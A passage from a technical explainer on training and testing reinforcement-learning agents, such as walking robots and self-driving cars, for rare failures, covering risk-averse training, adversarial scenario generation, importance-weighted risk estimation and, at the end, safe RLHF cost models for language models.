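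Each agent had 200,000 steps of ordinary training, followed by a million steps with or without CoachNet. The agents with CoachNet earned less reward during training, as one would expect given their harder episodes. In tests under natural conditions, they failed almost half as often as the others, and from 500,000 steps onward they also earned more reward on average.

The main limitation is that the first few steps must show whether an episode will be hard. They often do for a walking robot that starts off balance, but not for a delivery robot that meets a wet floor two minutes after leaving its dock. For the delivery robot, f would be about the same for every run, so the accepted runs would contain no more wet floors than usual. Amirloo Abolfathi and colleagues propose running predictions throughout long episodes. They say that in driving, the period that matters for a safety-critical decision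 is usually no more than ten seconds.

### Blindness to success in the Guarded Maze

CeSoR ("cross-entropy soft-risk"), an algorithm by Greenberg and colleagues, separates the sampler from the optimiser. In the maze where a guard may be watching the short path, it is meant to learn a policy with the best average return over the worst 5% of episodes, which means taking the long path.

The standard CVaR gradient never found this policy because of the blindness to success described earlier. An agent loses one point per step, up to 32, so one that wanders without reaching the goal or the guard ends with −32. Early in training, as many as 90% of episodes ended this way. The algorithm learned from the worst 20 of the 400 episodes in each batch. In most batches, all 20 had a return of exactly −32, so the gradient was zero. At some points in training, up to half the episodes in a batch took the long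 path, but none of them was ever among the worst 20.

Greenberg and colleagues prove that an agent in this position is very unlikely to escape. Suppose a fraction β of all episodes have the same lowest return, β is greater than the risk level α, and each batch contains N episodes. The probability of escaping within n updates is then at most

n × exp(−2N(β − α)²)

The algorithm can escape only if it draws a batch in which the lowest return is much rarer than usual. With β = 25%, α = 5% and N = 400, the chance of this within a million updates is less than one in ten million. A larger batch makes it even less likely, because the share of lowest returns in the batch is closer to the true share.

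The "soft-risk" part of CeSoR solves this problem by starting with an agent that is neutral towards risk. At update m out of M, the algorithm uses the risk level

α′ = max(α, 1 − (1 − α) × m / (0.8M))

In the maze experiment, M was 250 and α was 5%. The first updates therefore used almost every episode, update 100 used roughly the worst 53%, and updates from 200 onwards used the worst 5%. By the time the algorithm began to discard good episodes, the agent had learned to reach the goal.

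An agent that starts out neutral towards risk will tend to learn the short path, however, because that path has the best average. The second part of CeSoR, the sampler, counteracts this tendency. It controls the probability that a guard is present, which is naturally 20%, and the average payment the guard takes. Each update goes as follows:

1. Run 80 episodes under natural conditions and 320 under the sampler's current conditions.
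2. Use the 80 natural episodes to estimate the 5% quantile of the return.
3. Find the episodes with returns below that quantile, or below the 20% quantile of the sampler's own episodes if that is higher.
4. Move the sampler's settings to the average conditions in those bad episodes, using importance weights.
5. Update the policy at the current risk level α′, again with importance weights.

Repeating step 4 is the *cross-entropy method*, a general technique for finding conditions under which a rare event becomes common. If it has raised the guard's probability to 60%, about 208 of the 400 episodes will have a guard, compared with 80 under natural conditions. If we ignore the size of the payment, a sampled episode has a weight of 0.2 / 0.6 = 0.33 with a guard and 0.8 / 0.4 = 2 without one.

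The 80 natural episodes prevent the sampler from concentrating on one danger and missing another. If the agent learns to deal with guards but starts to fail in another condition, those failures still appear in the data. In the maze, the sampler raised the guard's payments early on. Once the agent kept to the long path, the guard no longer affected its return, so the sampler drifted back towards natural conditions.

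Greenberg and colleagues tested each part of CeSoR separately. With the sampler alone, the agent still ignored its successful episodes. With the gradual risk level alone, it learned to reach the goal but took the short path. It took the long path only when the two were combined.

The importance weights make this success harder to explain. With exact weights, the average update is the same whichever conditions the sampler chooses, so the sampler should not make the agent more cautious on average. It does make each update less noisy. Greenberg and colleagues prove that sampling exactly from the worst 5% of cases would cut the variance of the gradient estimate at least 20-fold, though a real sampler can only approximate this. They also restrict the weights to between 1/5 and 5 for numerical stability, which may also make the agent more cautious. An event that the sampler makes ten times as common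 should have a weight of 0.1, but it receives 0.2 and so counts twice as much as it should. Any oversampling left uncorrected in this way would favour the long path here.

In a driving task, a car had to follow an erratic leader for 30 seconds. The leader chose a new manoeuvre every 1.5 seconds and braked hard with a probability of 0.2% each time, so fewer than 4% of natural episodes contained an emergency stop. The sampler made turns and emergency stops more frequent until the average training episode was about as bad as the worst 1% of natural ones. Over the worst 1% of test episodes, the resulting agent's average cost was 28% lower than the baselines'. It avoided the rare accidents that the agent trained for the best average had, and it used both the accelerator and the brake less often.

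A third task involved renting servers to handle user requests. The CeSoR agent kept five servers running and added more when demand jumped. The agent trained with the standard CVaR gradient always kept eight running, which is safe but expensive. In all three tasks, the designer had to know which conditions to vary and be able to vary them. For example, a sampler that controls only the guard in the maze won't reveal that the floor is slippery.

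### Adversaries that leave a way out

An adversary that is too strong can make training useless. If a program controlling another car can always force a crash, every action has the same result, so the agent can't learn which actions are better. A scenario that the agent always survives has the same problem. The agent learns most from scenarios in which the outcome depends on what it does.

*From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) compares ways of generating and choosing adversarial traffic for training a self-driving policy. Its "solvable" generator is meant to produce attacks in which the car can still avoid crashing, and its "learnability-guided" sampler selects scenarios by how useful they are for training. The crash rates below come from tests in adversarial scenarios.

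| Training scenarios | How training chose among them | Crash rate | Steps until crash rate fell below 16% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed | At random | 18.7% | Not reached |
| Adversarial | At random | 16.0% | 950,000 |
| Solvable adversarial | At random | 14.8% | 693,000 |
| Solvable adversarial | Learnability-guided | 11.8% | 564,000 |

Making the attacks solvable lowered the crash rate by only 1.2 percentage points, which is less than the reported spread of 1.3 points for one method and 2.6 for the other. The evidence for faster learning is better, because training reached the same crash rate in 27% fewer steps. The choice of scenarios appears to matter more than the generator. The learnability-guided sampler reduced the crash rate by three points, while two other samplers, with rates of 14.7% and 14.9%, did no better than choosing at random. But all these tests used the kind of danger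 that the adversarial agents had practised, so they don't show whether the policy also crashes less in ordinary traffic.

The adversary's skill can also grow with the agent's. *Dynamically Expanding Capacity of Autonomous Driving with Near-Miss Focused Training Framework* (2024) borrows the idea from educational psychology that people learn well alongside someone slightly more capable. It alternates between training the self-driving car and training an attacking car, as in RARL. The attacking car aims for near misses, and the self-driving car learns to evade it and carry on driving. For the delivery robot, a simulated pedestrian could step out 3 m ahead in the first week, and 2.5 m ahead once the robot can cope with that. If the robot needs 2 m to stop, it would learn nothing about braking from a pedestrian who appears 1 m ahead, though it might learn to drive more slowly near doorways.

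### Crashes and near misses

Liu and Feng argue that crashes alone are not enough, because a policy gradient compares actions that led to bad results with actions that led to good ones. The critical data should therefore also include near misses, in which the car was in danger and got out of it. Not every part of a crash recording belongs in the critical data. If another car swerves in the last three seconds of a one-minute drive, the first 57 seconds may contain nothing relevant to safety.

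Suppose a robot crosses a wet lobby 100 times and falls 50 times. If it turned sharply before most of the falls but also in most of the safe crossings, turning isn't the cause. Only the crossings in which it slipped and recovered can show which movements helped it stay upright.

Liu's group at the University of Michigan tested this idea in a 2026 study in *Nature Communications*. According to University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars*, the motive was a "seesaw problem" in training. After engineers train the car on variations of one weakness, another side of that weakness appears, or a completely new one. The researchers changed the training data because redesigning the neural network would have taken too much time and money.

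They combined crashes with near misses, which Liu says occur a thousand times more often than crashes in simulated tests. An algorithm that learns from both gets far more critical data from the same amount of simulation. According to the Center for Connected and Automated Transportation's *Self-driving cars*, the method generates near misses in simulation and prioritizes them in training. The team then tested it at Mcity, the university's test facility for automated vehicles, and reported a 90% improvement in the vehicle's safety performance.

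The university's announcement does not define safety performance or give the baseline for the 90%, and a photo caption gives the improvement as "up to" 90%. The baseline matters. Suppose a car crashes in 100 of 1,000 dangerous scenarios before any extra training, and in 10 after training on crashes alone. If training on near misses as well cut crashes by 90% from the original 100, 10 would remain and the near misses would have added nothing, whereas a 90% cut from 10 would leave one. The announcement presents the result as an argument for near misses, which suggests the second comparison, but it contains no figures for a car trained only on crashes.

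The reasoning behind the method is sound and agrees with the results on solvable attacks. It is less clear how many near misses to include. If they outnumber crashes by a thousand to one and every example has equal weight, the crashes will have almost no influence on training. If the definition of a near miss is too loose, most of them will be ordinary driving, and the curse of rarity will return. A designer could start with a strict definition, such as the robot stopping within 20 cm of a person, and relax it only if it yields too few examples.

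### Overcaution and lost skills

An agent trained mostly in dangerous situations may act as if they were common. For example, a car that learns in a simulator where one pedestrian in ten runs into the road may refuse to pass anyone on a pavement. Liu and Feng describe a similar risk for models that predict how other road users will behave. Overestimating the probability of dangerous behaviour makes the car too cautious, while underestimating it leads to unexpected failures. Because the true probability may be around one in a million, even a small absolute error can be serious.

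The designer can detect this kind of overcaution by testing the agent under natural conditions. If the robot falls far less often than its budget allows and its deliveries have slowed down, the designer can apply importance weights or finish training under natural conditions, as CoachNet does. If the agent can observe the condition, better sensors or a larger network may also help it be cautious only when necessary.

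Oversampling can also leave the agent worse at ordinary tasks. If 95% of the robot's training runs have a wet floor, only 5% are dry, while 96% of its working runs will be. The robot may get very good at crossing puddles but never learn to take corners at full speed. A robot that already had this skill could lose it, because each update for wet floors changes the same network that controls it on dry ones.

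*Lamarck's Driving School* (2026), which uses evolutionary competition to search for good training strategies, includes an example of how much the mix of scenarios can matter. Three copies of the same driving policy trained on different mixes and then faced the same test scenario:

- The first copy, which had trained with small safety margins, accepted a narrow gap and hit another vehicle.
- Another had trained in the lightest traffic. It avoided the immediate conflict but then steered too far and left the road.
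- The last slowed down earlier, steered smoothly and completed the scenario.

The paper suggests that frequent practice in dense traffic with little room to yield may explain the collision, and that the second copy may have had too little practice at recovering near the edge of the road. It does not claim that any single feature of the training mix caused these results, and one test scenario would not be enough to show that. But the second copy's failure fits the seesaw pattern, in which a car that has learned to avoid one kind of accident has a different kind.

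The simplest protection is to keep a fixed share of ordinary episodes in every batch. CeSoR's share of 20% would give the robot at least 80 ordinary runs in every 400, of which about 77 would be dry. This share also limits the importance weights if the algorithm calculates each one from the combined probability of drawing an episode from either group. No weight can then exceed 1 / 0.2 = 5, so the algorithm doesn't need to clip large weights.

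After each round of training, the designer should also repeat a fixed set of test runs for every hazard the robot has practised, along with a large set of ordinary deliveries. Suppose the robot practises on wet floors in March and in crowded corridors in April. If its fall rate on wet floors rises from 2.5% to 6% in April, the designer can put some wet floors back into the training mix. A test that covered only crowded corridors would miss this increase.

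## Measuring rare failures by testing in risky situations

Suppose the delivery robot has finished training and completes 1,000 deliveries by the long route without falling. This is only weak evidence that it almost never falls, because a robot that falls in 0.1% of deliveries has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 without a fall, and one that falls in 0.2% has a 14% chance.

Like trainers, testers can make risky conditions more common so that rare failures occur more often. But testers who want to know how often the robot will fall in the real building also have to correct their results for this change.

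### What a clean record proves

If a robot fails with probability p in each run and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

If each run fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs drops to 5% when np is about 3. A tester who sees no failures in n runs can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For the robot, 600 runs without a fall support a budget of 0.5%, and 3,000 support a limit of 0.1%. One fall raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so a test with one fall would need about 950 runs to support the 0.5% budget.

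Human drivers have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car has no more than that, its makers would need 300 million miles without a fatal crash. The result would apply only to the version they tested, so they would have to start the count again after any update that might change the car's behaviour. The test runs also have to represent the conditions of use, since a thousand deliveries by a robot on one dry morning show little about how it handles wet floors.

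Estimating a rate takes even longer than bounding it. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, give the number of ordinary runs needed for a relative standard error of ε as

N > (1 − p) / (pε²)

Estimating the robot's failure rate of 0.1% with an error of 10% takes about 100,000 runs. For a failure rate of one in a billion, it takes 100 billion. In both cases, the tester has to wait for about 100 failures.

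When failures are rare, testing an agent can take longer than training it. Uesato and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid in fewer than 300,000 episodes, and the trained agent fell about once every 110,000 episodes. A tester would need to run more than 300,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall.

### Finding a failure and estimating a rate

In *failure search*, engineers look for any condition in which the agent fails, so that they can study the failure and fix it. In *risk estimation*, they measure how often the agent fails under natural conditions. The best tests for finding failures are poor for estimating how often they occur, and vice versa.

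Suppose a puddle sometimes forms by the lift and makes the robot fall in half the runs in which it appears. A tester who knew this could put the robot in front of the puddle and would need two runs on average to see a fall. Uesato and colleagues show that the fastest way to find a failure is to always run the condition with the highest probability of failure. But the tester would not learn how often the puddle forms or whether the robot also falls elsewhere. To estimate the overall failure rate, the tester has to cover every condition that contributes to it.

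### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

Uesato and colleagues tested both tasks on two kinds of simulated agent. One drove a car around randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other was the humanoid, which had to stay standing. The tester could choose the starting condition (the shape of the track or the humanoid's initial pose) but not the random events that followed.

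The method uses a neural network to predict the probability of failure from the starting condition. The fully trained humanoid agent falls too rarely to provide enough examples for this network, but earlier versions of the agent fell much more often, and the training records already include those falls. The network therefore learns from these records, excluding the beginning of training, when the agent failed very often. Its input also includes how far training had progressed and how much random noise the agent was adding to its actions.

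To search for a failure, the tester draws 1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses at random and runs the agent only on the one where the network predicts failure is most likely. If the agent succeeds, the tester starts again with a new draw. This saves time because the network can score a pose much faster than a simulator can run the humanoid.

To estimate the failure rate, the tester instead does the following:

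1. Draw a starting condition at its natural frequency and predict its failure probability f.
2. Keep the condition with probability √f. Otherwise, draw another.
3. Run the agent from the condition.
4. If the agent fails, count the failure as Z/√f, where Z is the average of √f over natural conditions.
5. After many runs, divide the total count by the number of runs.

The factor Z/√f is the condition's importance weight. Suppose Z is 0.02. In step 2, the tester keeps a condition with f = 4% a fifth of the time, and each failure under that condition counts as 0.1 failures. The tester keeps a condition with f = 0.01% only 1% of the time, and each failure under it counts as 2.

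The table compares this method with ordinary random testing. The search figures are medians over five agents. A "reliable" estimate is one that falls within a factor of 3 of the true rate 95% of the time.

| Goal | Agent | Episodes, ordinary testing | Episodes, with the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure | Driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Find one failure | Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |
| Reliable risk estimate | Driving | 11,000 | 750 |
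| Reliable risk estimate | Humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The predictor cuts the number of episodes needed to find a humanoid failure by a factor of more than 3,000, but the number needed to estimate the risk by a factor of only 34, because the estimate must also account for conditions where failure is less likely. The time needed to find a humanoid failure falls by a factor of about 61, much less than the number of episodes. Random testing took 77 hours on average, while the predictor's network took 70 minutes to train and its search took six minutes.

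A risk estimate that needs fewer test episodes also helps the designer choose which version of an agent to deploy. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid from different points in training. After 500,000 ordinary test episodes, 36 of them had never failed, so the tester could not rank them. The version chosen with the predictor-based estimate failed less than a third as often as the one chosen by ordinary testing. Reliability did not improve steadily during training, so taking the last version would have been a poor choice.

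### Do old and new agents fail alike?

Like CoachNet, the method assumes that the finished agent fails in the same kinds of situation as its predecessors, only less often. Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with a failure probability that is the product of two factors:

f(x, θ) = g(x) × h(θ)

Here g is the difficulty of starting condition x, and h is the general unreliability of agent version θ. If an early version fails 100 times as often as the final one, the predictor gets 100 times as many examples to learn g from. It may estimate h badly, but this does no harm because the error multiplies every prediction by the same factor. The order of the conditions stays the same, and the factor cancels out between Z and √f in the risk estimate.

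If the delivery robot's early falls came from fast cornering and its later ones only from wet floors, testing based on the predictor would focus on dry corners. The risk estimate would still be correct on average, as long as the predictor gives every failing condition a probability above zero, but getting it could take more runs than ordinary testing.

Uesato and colleagues propose running an ordinary test alongside the predictor-based one. The tester uses the ordinary test's estimate if that test finds several failures, and the predictor-based estimate otherwise. This at most doubles the amount of testing compared with an ordinary test alone. It does not protect against a bad predictor when failures are too rare for the ordinary test to find, which is when the predictor is needed. The results for the two simulated agents are good evidence that different versions of an agent can fail in similar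 situations, but a designer should check this for each new agent.

### The square-root rule and the robot's long route

The square root in step 2 comes from minimising the variance of the estimate. For conditions x with natural probability P(x), test probability Q(x) and failure probability f(x), the variance of the estimate from n runs is

(1/n) × ( Σ P(x)² f(x) / Q(x) − p² )

where p is the true failure rate. The sum is smallest when Q(x) is proportional to P(x)√f(x). If the agent fails in 64% of runs under one condition and 1% under another, the tester should therefore multiply the natural frequency of the former by 8 times as much as that of the latter, not 64 times as much.

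On the robot's long route, the estimate of the fall rate from 1,000 ordinary runs has a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, which is as large as the rate itself.

As the earlier calculation showed, wetting the floor in half the runs raises the expected number of falls from one to about 12.5, each with a weight of 0.08, and leaves the average estimate at 0.1%. The variances per run are:

ordinary testing: 0.001 − 0.001² = 0.000999

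half the floors wet: 0.0125 × 0.08² − 0.001² = 0.000079

Wetting the floor therefore cuts the variance by a factor of about 12.6. The standard deviation after 1,000 runs is about 0.028 percentage points, and matching it under natural conditions would take about 12,600 runs.

If the robot never falls on dry floors, the tester should wet the floor in every run under the square-root rule, which would halve the variance again. If the robot also fell in one dry run in 10,000, the tester should wet the floor in only about 40% of runs, because dry floors are so common that even a tiny risk there adds noticeably to the total. Wetting the floor in half the runs is therefore a sensible choice for a tester who isn't sure whether the robot ever falls on dry floors.

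### Changing conditions while the agent acts

Some hazards, such as a wet floor, are present when a run starts, but others can arise partway through, such as a visitor stepping into the robot's path. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses an adversary that can alter the environment's random events at every step.

Let v(s) be the probability that the agent will eventually fail from state s, with v(s) = 1 if s is itself a failure. The ideal adversary multiplies the natural probability of moving from s to s′ by v(s′) / v(s). Suppose the robot's current risk of failure is 0.1%, and a visitor has a 1% chance of stepping out, which would raise the risk to 5%. The adversary multiplies the 1% by 50, so the visitor steps out half the time.

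With exact values of v, every run would end in failure. A run's importance weight would be the product of v(s) / v(s′) over its steps, and the intermediate values would cancel, leaving the failure probability of the starting state. Every run would therefore give the exact answer, with zero variance. Because v is what the test is meant to estimate, the algorithm by Xu and colleagues starts with rough values and improves both the estimates and the adversary after each step. A minimum sampling probability stops the weight of any single step from growing without limit.

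In a small grid world where the agent failed about four times in 1,000 episodes, this method settled on an accurate estimate after 552 episodes, compared with 19,306 for ordinary testing. Its episodes were longer, so the saving in time steps was smaller, but it still needed only about a ninth as many as ordinary testing. The paper proves that the estimate converges for problems with finitely many states and actions.

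*Adaptive stress testing* also uses reinforcement learning to control the environment, but its purpose is failure search. As Corso and colleagues describe it, the algorithm looks for the most likely failure. In one application to self-driving cars, it controlled the movements of a pedestrian and the noise in the car's sensors. For a sequence of disturbances x₁, x₂, …, the most likely failure is the sequence that maximises

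log P(x₁) + log P(x₂) + …

among those that end in a crash. Suppose the car crashes if a pedestrian steps out (one chance in 1,000) while the sensors are moderately noisy (one in 100). It also crashes if the pedestrian sprints into the road (one in 10,000) just as the sensors fail completely (one in 100,000). The probabilities are one in 100,000 and one in a billion, so the algorithm prefers the former. An algorithm that was rewarded only for crashes would have no reason to prefer either.

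The probability of the most likely failure can be much lower than the failure rate, which includes every possible failure. If the robot could fall in 1,000 ways, each with a probability of one in a million, its failure rate would be 0.1%, but each way of falling would account for only a thousandth of that rate. Corso and colleagues also show that stress testing can concentrate on a single type of failure when others exist.

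### The dense-learning test environment

Testing in road traffic is harder than testing in the robot's corridor because a test can involve many vehicles, each making a new decision several times a second. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) describes how to train the surrounding traffic to test a self-driving car while accounting for how likely each crash would be on a real road.

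Most of the time, every surrounding vehicle follows a statistical model of ordinary driving, based on large sets of recorded trips. Every 0.1 seconds, the test environment checks whether the self-driving car could crash with another vehicle within about a second. If it could, the environment selects the most threatening vehicle and its most dangerous manoeuvre, and a neural network sets the probability that the vehicle makes it. The importance weight of the run changes only at these moments.

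The network has to learn from crashes, which are extremely rare. Feng and colleagues therefore remove *uncritical* states from its training data. In theory, a state is uncritical if nothing the surrounding vehicles do there would change the probability of a crash. In practice, the researchers identify these states using the same short-range crash estimate. They then connect each critical state directly to the next one.

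In one of their examples, a vehicle cuts in and the self-driving car brakes. Nothing critical happens for 2.8 seconds, or 28 steps, before another vehicle changes lanes and causes a crash. Removing those 28 steps lets the training signal pass directly from the lane change to the cut-in that made it possible. The steps are removed only from the training data for the surrounding traffic, so the test drives still include them.

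Leaving out uncritical states removes noise without biasing the policy gradient, as with the ordinary samples in Liu and Feng's analysis. In one experiment, the network controlled eight vehicles and had to cause as many crashes as possible. Leaving out the uncritical states discarded 99.3% of the data. The network then learned to cause crashes, while ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress.

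To measure risk, the network has a different goal, which is to minimise the variance of the crash-rate estimate. Its reward is zero for a run without a crash. For a run with one, it is

−(weight under the current network) × (weight under the policy that collected the data)

The penalty is therefore largest for crashes with large weights. The network can reduce it by making these crashes more common in the test, which lowers their weights. But if the network collected its own training data, it could also reduce the penalty by avoiding these crashes, and the test would then miss them. In an experiment, a test using a network trained this way underestimated the crash rate. Feng and colleagues instead collect data with a fixed policy that attempts a dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time when one is possible.

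The table shows the number of tests needed for the 90% confidence interval to extend no more than 30% of the estimate to either side. Ordinary testing reaches this precision after about 30 crashes.

| Setting | Ordinary tests | Tests with trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
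| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car, highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car, urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

On the shortest highway, the tested car crashed about 20,000 times as often as in natural traffic, but testing was only about 2,100 times faster because the crashes had uneven weights. If every crash had had the same weight, about 9,000 tests would have been enough, but the uneven weights added about 82,000 more.

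The speed-ups on the test tracks are not comparable with those in simulation because the researchers used simpler traffic models on the tracks. Even 10,000 laps with a real car would have been a great deal of work for a university group. The surrounding vehicles were also virtual, and the car received their positions by radio. This setup safely tests how a car responds to traffic, but not whether its cameras would have detected the other vehicles.

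The simulation results are strong evidence that the weighting reproduces the traffic model's crash rate. Feng and colleagues ran 234 million episodes of ordinary simulated traffic for comparison, and the weighted crash rates agreed with the rates in those episodes overall and for each type of crash. How close these rates are to those on real roads depends on how well the model imitates real drivers. The model covers vehicles and road layouts but not, for example, bad weather.

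### Generating dangerous scenes

Many methods for generating dangerous traffic scenarios start from a recorded scene and change how the other road users behave. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* that some recordings are poor starting points. In a large dataset from the self-driving company Waymo, the central car never moves in 20% of scenes, and 30% of scenes begin with no other road user within 10 m.

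The AdvScene method generates the starting scene of a driving test. A diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, first learns to produce realistic roads and traffic and to insert an extra vehicle. Reinforcement learning then adjusts only this vehicle, including its starting position and destination. The reward is highest if the tested car drives into something, lower for a near miss, and negative if the extra vehicle collides with the tested car within the first second, before the tested car has time to react.

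Across 12 combinations of driving programs, the tested car caused a crash in 0.97% of AdvScene's scenes, compared with 0.15% of recorded ones. Part of this increase came from simply giving the tested car a distant destination, so that it had to move. This raised the rate from 0.14% to 0.38% before any reinforcement learning. On one pair of driving programs, drawing about eight scenes from the original generator and keeping the most dangerous one also matched AdvScene.

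The total number of crashes would have been a misleading measure of success. A competing generator, SceneControl, produced crashes in 9.07% of scenes, more than twice AdvScene's 4.20%, but the tested car was at fault in only 0.87% of scenes. Many of the other crashes may reflect the behavior of the traffic more than that of the car.

Ruan and colleagues, whose generator looks for crashes that the tested car could have avoided, use the laws of motion to identify them. They calculate how much space two vehicles need if both react instantly and brake as hard as possible. For vehicles driving towards each other, this distance is

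v₁² / 2a₁ + v₂² / 2a₂

where v is speed and a is maximum braking deceleration. At 10 m/s each, with a maximum deceleration of 8 m/s², they need 12.5 m. If the gap is smaller, the method checks whether swerving could still prevent the crash. Training rewards the generator for endangering the car while keeping the scene above a chosen level of feasibility. Ruan and colleagues report that collision rates rose by 6.2 percentage points, and that driving programs crashed less after further training on these scenes.

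It makes sense to leave out unavoidable crashes when looking for faults in the software. But a risk estimate should include them at their natural frequency, because they also hurt people.

Neither of these generators replaces a risk estimate. AdvScene, for example, does not calculate how likely its scenes are in real traffic, so nobody can convert its 0.97% into a crash rate. Wu and colleagues also found that AdvScene mainly learns the weaknesses of one driving program and does not transfer to others, so a designer who changes the program would have to retrain the generator.

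### Missed failure types

A sampler that has found one type of failure may never find another. Corso and colleagues tested their estimation method on a pendulum that random pushes could tip to the left or the right. The true failure rate was about two in 100,000. When the sampler drew its pushes from a single bell-shaped distribution, it tended to find failures in only one direction, and the estimated failure rate was about half the true one. With two distributions, each could specialise in one direction, and the average error fell to 10%.

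The faulty estimates were also consistent. Over ten repetitions, they were 51% too low on average, with a standard deviation of two percentage points. Repeating the experiment would have falsely reassured a tester, because repetition reveals random error but not a type of failure that every repetition misses.

A similar problem arises when testers design their scenarios around a stand-in for the real car. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, simulated a car that overtakes two others while one of them also pulls out to overtake. When the test environment was based on a stand-in more cautious than the tested car, the estimates did not converge to the true crash rate. That environment rarely included situations in which the tested car would crash but the stand-in would not.

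When the tests averaged over three stand-ins, with normal, aggressive and cautious driving styles, they converged to the right answer for all three cars in the study. They were 27 to 36 times faster than ordinary tests, and adjusting the mix of stand-ins to each car made them 43 to 46 times faster. These speed-ups are much smaller than those of Feng and colleagues.

As another precaution, testers can include some natural runs in every test. If 200 of the robot's 1,000 test runs use natural conditions and none ends in an unexpected type of fall, the tester can be 95% confident that such falls happen in less than 1.5% of natural runs. Natural runs would therefore catch a common hazard that the designer had overlooked, but not a rare one. In the pendulum experiment, adding natural runs did not improve the estimates, perhaps because none of them contained a failure.

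### Exploding weights

An estimate can be correct on average and still be too low nearly every time. Suppose the robot falls in 0.1% of dry runs and 2.5% of wet ones, for a true fall rate of about 0.2%. The tester believes that dry floors are safe and wets the floor in 990 of 1,000 runs, so each of the ten dry runs has a weight of 96. In 99% of such tests, none of the dry runs contains a fall, and the estimate is about 0.1%, half the true rate. In the other 1%, a single dry fall adds 9.6 percentage points to the estimate, which brings the average over all tests up to the true rate.

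The problem gets worse when the tester changes many steps in each run. Suppose a visitor has a 1% chance of stepping out at each of 100 steps, and the tester raises it to 10%. Under natural conditions, no visitor steps out in 37% of runs, but in the test this happens in only about one run in 38,000, and that run gets a weight of nearly 14,000. If the robot sometimes falls in runs where no visitor steps out, the test will almost certainly miss those falls.

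Feng and colleagues control this by changing the behaviour of only one vehicle at a time, and only at critical moments. All other decisions keep their natural probabilities, so they don't change the weight. Mixing natural runs into the test also limits the largest weight, as it does in training.

The tester should look at the individual weights as well as the final estimate. When half the test floors are wet, a fall on a dry floor has a weight of 1.92 and counts as much as 24 falls on wet floors. If one failure contributes most of the estimate, the tester needs more runs under the conditions that produced it. If no failure has a large weight, the sampler may be working well, or the test may have missed the failures that would have had large weights.

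### Reusing test cases in training

Training an agent on a test it failed is a natural response, but it may teach the agent to handle that case without making it safer in general. If the robot fell at a puddle beside the lift, further practice there may teach it to avoid that spot while it still falls in puddles elsewhere. Passing the same test again would therefore not show that the robot can handle other puddles.

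Uesato and colleagues searched for failures by starting each agent from the conditions that had made it fail during training, beginning with the most recent. For the humanoid, this method took a median of about 10,000 episodes to find a failure, usually far fewer than random testing. But one of the five humanoid agents passed every one of these old cases and still failed in others, so a tester who relied on this method alone would have declared it safe.

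Old failures are still worth keeping, because rerunning them shows whether an update has brought back a known fault. But to measure the failure rate, the tester should draw new conditions that weren't used in training. The failure predictor can help choose them, even though it learned from the training data, because the importance weights correct for its choices.

Choosing an agent by its test results can spoil the test in the same way, even if no agent trained on it. Suppose a designer tests 50 versions of the robot in 1,000 ordinary runs each and picks one that never fell. If every version actually falls in 0.5% of runs, there is a 28% chance that at least one never falls during the test. The 3/n rule would then wrongly put that version's fall rate below 0.3%. The rule applies to an agent chosen before the test, so the designer should test the chosen version again on new runs and report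 only that result.

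## Applying both approaches to language-model agents

Agents that act through text instead of motors can also avoid risky states or practise in them. A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It becomes an agent when a program carries out some of that text as commands, called *tool calls*, which might search the web or change a file. The state is all the text in the model's input, including the results of earlier tool calls. The action is the next token or, on a coarser view, a whole reply or tool call. An episode may be a single reply or a task that lasts for hours.

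Harm is harder to express as a cost for a language-model agent than for the delivery robot. A sensor can detect when the robot falls, but deciding whether a reply is harmful takes judgement. The harm from a tool call also depends on where it runs. Deleting every record in a database may be routine in a test environment but disastrous in a hospital.

Logical shields and control barrier functions need a model of the agent's environment, and nobody has a complete enough model of the internet or of what a person will type next. Developers therefore rely on systems trained to judge harm and on *sandboxes*, isolated computers that limit what a command can affect.

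### Safe RLHF

Many chat models learn partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies to the same prompt, and a *reward model* learns to predict which reply they prefer. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

A single reward has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai and colleagues separated the two and wrote the problem as a constrained one. For a prompt x and a reply y, the model should

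maximise E[r(x, y)] subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ d

where the reward r comes from labels for helpfulness and the cost c from labels for harm. *BeaverTails* (2023), which presents a dataset of such labels, supports the separation. The helpfulness reward had no significant correlation with whether people had labelled a reply safe.

*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) sets out how the cost model learns. People mark which of two replies is more harmful and label each one as safe or unsafe. If the more harmful reply has a predicted cost of c₁ and the other has c₂, the training loss is

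−log σ(c₁ − c₂) − log σ(s₁c₁) − log σ(s₂c₂)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), and s is 1 for an unsafe reply and −1 for a safe one. The first term teaches the model to rank the replies, and the other two teach it to give unsafe replies positive costs and safe replies negative ones. For an unsafe reply, the matching term is 0.13 if the predicted cost is 2 and 2.13 if it is −2.

A limit on average cost is weaker when costs can be negative, because very safe replies can offset harmful ones. If 90% of replies have a cost of −1 and 10% have a cost of 5, the average is −0.4, so the model would meet a limit of zero even though one reply in ten is clearly harmful.

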